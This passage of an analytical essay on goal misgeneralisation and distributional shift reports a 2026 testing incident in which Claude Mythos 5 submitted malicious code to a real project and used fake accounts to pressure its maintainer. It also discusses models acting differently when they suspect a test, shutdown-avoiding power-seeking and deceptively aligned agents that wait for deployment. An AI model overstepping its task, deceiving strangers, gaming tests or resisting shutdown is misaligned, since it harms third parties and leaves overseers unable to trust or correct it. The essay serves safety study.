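An agent can give inconsistent answers while keeping the same objective. For example, a student who guesses at the hardest exam questions will give different answers on different days, but wants a good mark every time.

Finally, these tasks had well-defined correct answers, and none was designed to distinguish a right goal from a wrong one. The red-seeking planner makes no errors in mazes where every door is red, so its wrong objective would not add to its bias until a maze had a door of another colour. Hägele and colleagues expect that AI failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They add that this could change when the training objective is badly chosen, because more capable models would pursue it more accurately. Their results are good evidence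 that long tasks produce erratic failures, but much weaker evidence about what a model will do when its objective conflicts with its developers' wishes.

### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested several models' hacking skills. In one exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the model's safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. No harm resulted.

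AISI then replayed the scenario in simulation to find out why. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. The accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that the model often gave invalid justifications for concluding that its targets were part of the simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

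The model may have had getting the flag as its only internal objective, but other kinds of system would behave the same way. Telling the model that its target is real resembles devaluing the rats' food, since it makes the consequences of an attack much worse, and behaviour that doesn't change after such news may be a habit. Mythos 5 may have learned in training to try every possible route to a flag, and kept doing so. Its answers to the direct questions showed that it could work out the harm, but not whether that knowledge affected its choice of action.

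It may also have disbelieved what the testers told it. It would have been right to do so in the replays, because the people in them were simulated.

More informative tests would change what the attack achieves. If a permitted route to the flag were just as easy, a planner that attacks only to get the flag should have less reason to attack. If the attack clearly couldn't lead to the flag, such a planner should drop it, while a model acting from habit might continue. Even a model that passed both tests might have no lasting objective of its own. The prompt asked for the flag, so the model might just be following instructions with too little regard for third parties.

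Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The evidence supports this as a judgement about the model's disposition, whether the behaviour comes from search or from habit. A tendency to deceive strangers in pursuit of a task is dangerous in either case. The mechanism matters for predicting where else the tendency will appear, but behaviour in one family of scenarios can't establish which mechanism is at work.

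Models other than Mythos 5 were also involved. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 attempts against outsiders during the British tests. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this type in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models, so greater capability evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will respect the limits of its task.

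### When a model suspects a test

Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, and they also remarked more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from training, but it may not if the models held back because they recognised a test.

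The move from testing to use is an unusual distributional shift, because a model may notice it and change its behaviour for that reason. Suppose a model attacks in 2% of runs when it suspects a test and in 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of test runs, testers will see attacks in 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8% of them. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real tasks, it will attack in 18.2% of them. The rates differ only because the model suspects a test less often in real tasks. A model might behave well in tests strategically, but it could also do so without any such plan, because training may have taught it to be more careful with prompts that look like safety tests.

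Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. If a model harms people only because it thinks they are simulated, a test will make it look more dangerous than it is. A charitable reading of Mythos 5's attacks is that it thought they were simulated, and in August 2026 AISI was still unsure, according to Axios, "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". The later finding that the model often attacked even where it acknowledged real harm makes that reading less convincing. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. Otherwise testers could excuse any model that said the situation wasn't real, however poor its grounds for thinking so.

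A planner with a sound objective could still cause harm if it had good reason to believe something false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, but this doesn't show how often models would behave this way if they could, because many of those runs had no internet access.

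More realistic tests should reduce suspicion, but capable agents can learn a lot from small clues. In an experiment AISI described in April 2026, an agent in a closed test environment identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite initial countermeasures.

Testers can also compare runs in which a model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't. But the model may mention a test mainly in the least realistic scenarios, where it might have behaved differently anyway, and it may suspect a test without mentioning it. A fairer comparison would change the model's belief about whether it is being tested while keeping the task the same. AISI tried this by telling Mythos 5 that its target was real, and the attacks continued at the same rate, but the model may not have believed the statement.

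## Why staying capable can be worse than breaking down

If a system breaks down in an unfamiliar situation, people lose the work they wanted it to do there. If it stays capable, it may do that work, or it may skilfully pursue something else. So a system that keeps pursuing its internal objective after a shift isn't obviously better than one that stops working.

### Two kinds of robustness

Engineers usually measure robustness by how far a system's score on the training objective falls after a shift. In *2-D Robustness*, Vladimir Mikulik argues that this single number doesn't capture an important difference between failures. In the maze with the blue door, an agent that wanders aimlessly and an agent that walks straight to a red object both miss the door, so both score badly. Mikulik proposes two axes instead: capability robustness, which the wandering agent lacks, and alignment robustness,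 which the red-seeking agent lacks.

Mikulik matches these two outcomes to what Paul Christiano calls *benign* and *malign* failures. In a benign failure the system breaks, while in a malign failure it competently achieves something other than the training objective. Benign failures can still be deadly, as when an autopilot breaks in mid-air. But Mikulik thinks malign failures are more dangerous in general, because a capable enough system might hinder people who try to shut it down. This harm requires capability robustness, since the system's skills must carry over to situations in which people try to shut it down.

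If we treat capability robustness and alignment robustness as separate axes, more of the first is good only as far as the second matches it. Mikulik suggests that for some systems we might prefer total confusion to competence at the wrong thing. We would miss this if we measured robustness on a single scale, where more always looks better.

He admits there is no obvious way to measure the two axes. One commenter suggested inferring a reward function from the system's behaviour after the shift, then counting how much training a new system needs to do equally well on it. But inferring the reward requires an assumption about how well the system plans, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. Another commenter gave the example of robots that plan by searching near an initial guess. Even when a programmer has written the right reward by hand, these robots often do badly in new surroundings because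 the search gets stuck. Anyone who assumed that such a robot plans well would infer the wrong reward and mistake poor planning for an alignment failure. The same commenter thought people can often tell the difference in practice, for example by giving the system a little more training or a different prompt.

As systems improve, capability failures may become rarer while alignment failures may become worse, so developers can't rely on systems breaking down as a lasting safeguard.

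### Working out the trade-off

Suppose that after a shift a system's objective is the right one with probability $p$, where "right" means that achieving it gives people what they want. If the system stays capable, people gain $G$ when the objective is right and lose $H$ when it is wrong. If it breaks down, they lose $F$ either way. Staying capable is better on average only if

$$pG - (1-p)H > -F, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{H-F}{G+H}.$$

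Take $G = F = 1$, so that success is worth as much as a breakdown costs. The required probability then depends on the harm from a wrong objective:

| Harm $H$ | Staying capable is better if |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | always |
| 1 | $p$ is above 0 |
| 2 | $p$ is above 0.33 |
| 10 | $p$ is above 0.82 |
| 100 | $p$ is above 0.98 |
| 1,000 | $p$ is above 0.998 |

When $H$ is 100, the exact threshold is 99/101. When $H$ is smaller than $F$, staying capable is better even if the objective is certainly wrong, because a breakdown would do more harm. For the autopilot, $F$ might also be 100, equal to $H$, and then any chance that the objective is right favours staying capable.

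The probability $p$ is the chance that two conditions both hold. The internal objective has to agree with the training objective, and the training objective has to express what people want. Hubinger and colleagues call these the problems of inner and outer alignment, respectively. If each condition independently has a 99% chance of holding, both hold with probability 0.9801, just below the threshold for $H = 100$.

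Capability also comes in degrees. If the system stays capable with probability $c$, its average value is

$$c\,[pG - (1-p)H] - (1-c)F.$$

With $H = 100$ and $p = 0.9$, raising $c$ from 0 to 1 lowers this value from −1 to −9.1. With $p = 1$, the same change raises it from −1 to 1. Better alignment adds more value when the system is more likely to stay capable. Raising $p$ by one percentage point adds about 1 if the system always stays capable, and nothing if it always breaks down.

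So the 2019 claim is reassuring when a system's internal objective is right. The door-seeking planner takes the detour when a wall goes up, without needing to be retrained. If it can foresee a change to its own objective, it also has a reason to prevent that change, which helps preserve the objective whether it is good or bad. A system that doesn't search can still break down in a harmful way, as when the rule-following lander steers into a red crater.

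The formula is crude because it treats all wrong objectives as equally harmful, and it treats $H$ as fixed although a more capable system can do more damage. But it separates the disputes that matter here: how large $H$ is, how small $p$ is, and whether anyone could determine $p$ before the shift.

### Why a wrong objective might be very harmful

An agent that runs past a coin in a video game harms nobody, so the claim that $H$ is large needs an argument. The usual one is that systems with very different objectives would all have reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. Joseph Carlsmith stresses in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that this argument rests on the premise that power is useful for pursuing most objectives, not on the premise that humans seek power and AI systems will be like them.

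Krakovna and Kramar (2023) turn this into a theorem about distributional shift in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal. In CoinRun, this set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level. They assume training gives the agent one of these goals at random. The agent then enters a new situation, where it can shut down or do something else.

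Suppose that an agent can shut down or go to any of nine rooms and stay there, and that each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. A reward collected at every step in a room then counts 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times as much as the same reward collected once for shutdown. If the agent's goal gives 20 points for shutdown and 1 point per step in any room, shutdown earns 20 and staying in a room earns 10, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the rewards for shutdown and one of the rooms, staying in that room earns 200 and shutdown earns 1, so the agent avoids shutdown.

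The agent never met these states in training, so the swapped goal fits the training data exactly as well as the original. Swapping with each of the nine rooms produces a different goal, so for every compatible goal that favours shutdown, at least nine others favour avoiding it. With $n$ states the agent can keep revisiting, the share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown is at least $n/(n+1)$. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) had proved the general counting result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. It covers many agents that are far from optimal, as long as changing their target can change their choices.

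Alexander Turner objected to the premise that an agent learns a goal at all, although he had co-written the result that the theorem uses. He doubted that trained networks represent a reward function internally and optimise it. His main example was the maze network with the mouse and the cheese, which he had helped to study. Another participant replied that the theorem doesn't require an internal representation, only that the agent behave as if it were optimising some reward function. Turner answered that one can nearly always find such a function afterwards, and that a useful assumption should predict behaviour in advance.

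Choosing a goal at random does badly on that test. Most reward functions that fit the mouse's training give no particular weight to cheese or the top-right corner once the mouse is in a new maze. A mouse with a goal drawn at random from them would almost never head for either, but the real mouse heads for one or the other. Turner had predicted that behaviour by asking what the network had often earned reward for.

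Krakovna accepted that the set of compatible goals doesn't predict how a network will generalise, but maintained that it can still predict a tendency to seek power. Turner agreed that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but thought the assumptions were improbable. He still thought power-seeking was reasonably likely for other reasons.

The assumption that goals are drawn at random seems to be the weakest premise. Training might favour goals that accept shutdown or goals that avoid it, and we can't tell which by counting them. For the same reason, the number of compatible objectives doesn't determine how likely pseudo-alignment is.

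The theorem also requires that rewards are never negative. If an agent loses 2 points once for shutting down and 1 point per step in every room, staying loses it 10 points in total, so it shuts down, and no swap changes that. Agents in the red-door maze also lost a point for every step, so this case isn't unusual. The agent must also give enough weight to later steps, no training state may be reachable from the new situation, and the shutdown state itself must be new. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that has practised shutting down in training, though this doesn't prove that such an agent would be safe.

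*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that the idea that power is useful for many goals is partly true, but argues that it may be of little help in predicting what future agents will do. The idea is more helpful if agents will have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. This fits the nine rooms, where the agent gives up nothing by avoiding shutdown and can then stay in whichever room it likes best. A real agent with a small chance of success and a large penalty for failure might reasonably not try to avoid shutdown.

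Carlsmith also allows that it might not be very hard to train systems not to seek power if developers actively try, which evolution never did. But he expects systems that plan strategically for flawed objectives to have an incentive to seek power by default. Systems that don't plan lack this incentive, so this argument for a large $H$ applies mainly to systems that search.

### Whether capability generalises further than alignment

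In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares argues that an AI system's objective will become less likely to be right just as the system becomes more capable. He expects some system to become skilled in fields far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and its alignment to fail at the same time. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

He starts from the claim that many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. He compares good reasoning to a well that systems slide into from many directions. The system's objective can still vary freely, because a system can reason well in pursuit of almost any goal, and nothing comparable pulls the objective towards what people want. He argues that a system that reasons well will also notice that constraints such as accepting shutdown get in the way of its objective.

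Soares imagines developers who train a system in many simulated games. It learns to pursue goals that they describe in English, to let certain characters remove it from play, and not to convince itself that bad outcomes are unlikely. He predicts that after the leap in capability, the system will still form realistic beliefs, because they are useful for any objective, but will no longer be willing to accept removal.

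*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the interpretability company Goodfire AI, suggests why a model might correct its false beliefs but keep its bad desires. For example, a model might learn the false rule that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with 2. When it uses the rule to model a suspension bridge, the results don't fit, so it looks for the mistake and corrects it. By contrast, if training meant to make the model kind also leaves it wanting people to depend on it, the model may notice this desire, but the desire doesn't make any calculation fail. Whether the model tries to remove it depends on the model's other desires.

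The maze planners show the same asymmetry. A planner that runs into an invisible wall gets evidence that its map is wrong. A red-seeking planner that reaches a red object gets what its internal objective favours, so the experience gives it no reason to change. A search process constantly tests its world model, but it judges outcomes by its objective and doesn't test the objective itself.

This self-correction works only if a system can detect the error and learn from it. The Go program KataGo misjudged ring-shaped groups even with far more search than it needed for superhuman play, and its developers had to retrain it.

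Beren Millidge argues for nearly the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He points out that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Young children know what they want long before they can get it. The *reward model* that scores a system's answers in training from human feedback often needs only a small addition to a network that already understands language. People also write about their values constantly, so a system that learns from their writing should learn a good deal about those values.

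Soares and Millidge could both be partly right. A system may describe human values very well in its world model and still use something else to rank its plans. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish *internalising* the training objective, where it becomes the internal objective, from merely *modelling* it, where the system knows what it is. They also describe a middle route, in which the internal objective points to the system's own model of the training objective. Millidge's evidence suggests that systems can model human values well, and it would also support good behaviour if developers could reliably build such a pointer. He says he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in a system that only partly relies on explicit planning. He also warns that a policy might find inputs that a reward model scores wrongly, which is the same problem as the overrated options found by a long search.

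In the discussion of *Will capabilities generalise more?*, one participant argued that training on human preferences corrects a model's values just as training on facts corrects its beliefs. Others replied that people often can't tell when something has gone wrong, even in hindsight, so training corrects the model towards what looks good to them. The response was that people are inconsistent mostly about borderline cases, and would reliably object to a plan that caused mass death if they understood what it involved. But it is hard for people to understand a plan devised by a system more capable than they are.

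The asymmetry in self-correction seems sound for a system with a settled internal objective and no further training, but it gives much less support to the prediction of a sudden turn. One commenter asked Soares why a system shouldn't become a superhuman scientist well before it becomes a coherent pursuer of goals, even if both abilities have similar foundations. The commenter noted that matter and energy are the same thing at a deep level, but learning to produce huge amounts of energy didn't let anyone produce huge amounts of matter. When the skills grow gradually, developers may also get a chance to correct the objective along the way.

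### What the evolution analogy adds

Soares's central analogy is human evolution, which Hubinger and colleagues also use. He stresses that humans kept pursuing substitutes for genetic fitness, such as good food and sex, even after they could reason about fitness. They invented condoms instead of adopting fitness as their goal.

Hubinger and colleagues explain why selection might produce such substitutes. Food and the avoidance of pain are easy to pursue directly, and in the ancestral environment they went along with reproduction. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A dislike of pain makes this calculation unnecessary. Training could similarly reduce the computation a learned optimiser needs by giving it a convenient but wrong internal objective, which makes such objectives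 more likely in complicated environments.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the analogy between human evolution and AI development. At a conservative two updates per second, a human brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. In most animals, everything the brain learned is lost at death. Once human culture could pass on even one part in 10,000, knowledge could accumulate about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. Pope argues that this explains the sudden growth in human capabilities, and that AI training has no comparable loss of learning for developers to fix. He still thinks fast progress is possible if AI systems contribute to AI research or gather their own training data, but he expects current alignment methods to carry over reasonably well.

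Pope's other reason bears more directly on distributional shift. Each person's brain starts afresh and keeps learning throughout life, so ancient and modern humans are more like two training runs in different environments than one trained system before and after a shift. Developers can also watch a system and retrain it, whereas evolution couldn't intervene when people's behaviour stopped promoting their genetic fitness.

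*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope's conclusion goes too far, because fully understanding one historical case doesn't mean we can never cite it as evidence about another. It adds that applying that standard consistently would rule out most arguments from precedent. Other critics replied that the two levels of learning aren't essential, since any selection process that works on complicated data will find many substitutes that perform well there and fail elsewhere, unless something about the process favours the right ones. Pope answered that most of the difference in outcomes comes from what each process adjusts. Genes mostly set up the brain's rewards and ways of learning, while a network's parameters can specify behaviour much more directly. He added that if evolution had selected behaviour directly, it would have roughly approximated gradient descent.

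Pope seems right that we can't use the evolution analogy to predict how quickly capability will grow or how often gradient descent will produce a wrong objective. But as his critics argue, it still seems to illustrate how selection for one thing can produce a capable pursuer of another. We no longer need the analogy to show this, because researchers have trained networks that skilfully pursue the wrong goal after a shift, and they could inspect and repeat those runs.

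### An agent that waits for the shift

Deceptive alignment could stop people from discovering a wrong objective by testing, a hope that all of these arguments leave open. In the 2019 paper's example, an agent on a 3×3 grid has the objective of reaching corner B in as many of five episodes as possible. If it goes there in either of the first two, training permanently changes its objective to reaching corner A.

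By going to A until training ends, the agent reaches B three times instead of once. It pursues the same internal objective in all five episodes, and the shift changes only which path best achieves it.

This supports the 2019 claim, but awkwardly, because the agent pursues its internal objective perfectly robustly and yet nobody could have predicted its later behaviour from its earlier behaviour. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) predicts the same pattern on a larger scale. It argues that a misaligned system would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and would seek power more directly once it detected that it had moved from training to deployment.

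Hubinger and colleagues (2019) set demanding conditions for deceptive alignment. The agent must care about what happens after training has updated it, know roughly what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end. An agent that cares only about the current episode would pursue its own objective immediately, revealing it during training. Hubinger and colleagues don't claim to know how often training would produce an agent that meets all three conditions.

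If it does happen, ordinary testing can't raise $p$ far enough. Suppose that out of 100 trained systems, 90 have the right objective, 8 pursue a wrong one openly, and 2 have a wrong one but wait to pursue it. Perfect tests of visible behaviour remove the 8. Of the remaining 92, 90 have the right objective, so $p$ is 0.978. That is below the 0.980 needed when $H$ is 100, and more tests of the same kind would not raise $p$ further.

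One might try to hide the end of training from the agent. If it can't tell which episode it is in, it has to choose a fixed probability $b$ of going to B each time, and on average it reaches B

$$b + (1-b)b + 3b(1-b)^2$$

times. The best choice is $b = 5/9$, which gives about 1.13 visits instead of 3. (Hubinger and colleagues put the best probability at about 0.61, but the rules as they state them give 5/9.) Hiding the shift doesn't remove the incentive to go to B, but it makes the agent much easier to catch, because it now has an 80% chance of going there at least once while training can still correct it.

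It would be much harder to hide from an advanced system that its training had ended. It might notice that it has run for longer, or has more memories, than it ever did in training. It might wait for evidence that nobody could fake in training, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to have factorised by then. Current models already say in many tests that they suspect they are being tested, although that alone doesn't show that they hold back because of a hidden objective.

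### Restricting tasks or training caution

The most direct way to avoid trouble from a shift is to give a system only tasks like those it trained on. With $H = 100$ and $G = 1$, using a system in an unfamiliar situation is better than not using it only if $p$ is above 100/101, or about 0.99. If $p$ is 0.985, a system that stays capable is better than one that breaks down, but leaving the system off is better than either.

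People often build machine learning systems to solve new problems, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that a strict ban on distributional shift would rule out every problem that couldn't have come up in training. It might even rule out moving a robot from a simulator to the real world. Small differences are usually harmless for an ordinary system, but a deceptive one needs only a difference it can detect to change its behaviour. The restriction is therefore least effective against deceptive systems, where it is most needed.

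A company could also make money for a long time from a system that loses on average whenever it is used outside its training data. Suppose that the system earns 1 point on every familiar task and loses an average of 9.1 in every unfamiliar situation, as it does when $p = 0.9$. Using it everywhere still gains points on average as long as fewer than about 10% of its tasks are unfamiliar.

The alternative is to let a system meet new situations but train it to act cautiously in them. Millidge suggests that a system unsure how good an outcome is can assume it is bad. He concedes that this is a poor rule for an agent that needs to explore, but thinks it sensible when a mistake about values could be disastrous. Stuart Armstrong similarly proposes that a system should become careful or ask people when its concepts stop fitting the situation.

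How well caution works depends mostly on the cases it misses. With $p = 0.9$ and $H = 100$ as before, and a 1-point penalty for stopping to ask, a system averages −0.73 if it stops in 90% of the situations where its objective would lead it astray and, needlessly, in 30% of those where it would have done well. That is far better than −9.1 for a system that never stops, but only slightly better than −1 for one that always does. If the system stops in 99% of the dangerous situations instead, its average rises to 0.16, because it misses fewer of them and each miss loses 100 points.

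A system can only stop for situations that it recognises as unfamiliar, and it has to learn to recognise them from familiar ones. The red-seeking planner may detect nothing unusual about a red object in a maze, because every maze it has seen so far contained red things. It has no doubt that red is good. It would help if the planner doubted whether its designers wanted red things at all, but such doubt doesn't serve a system's own objective unless that objective already refers to what the designers wanted. A deceptive agent might even learn to ask for help at all the right moments during training and stop asking afterwards.

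Caution can also endanger the people it should protect. A system that assumes the worst about anything unfamiliar might assume the worst about an unfamiliar kind of shutdown and try to avoid it. Developers could prevent that by making shutdown a routine part of training, and Krakovna and Kramar's theorem would then no longer apply to the system. But the developers in Soares's story did much the same in their games, and he expects that training to be among the first things to fail.
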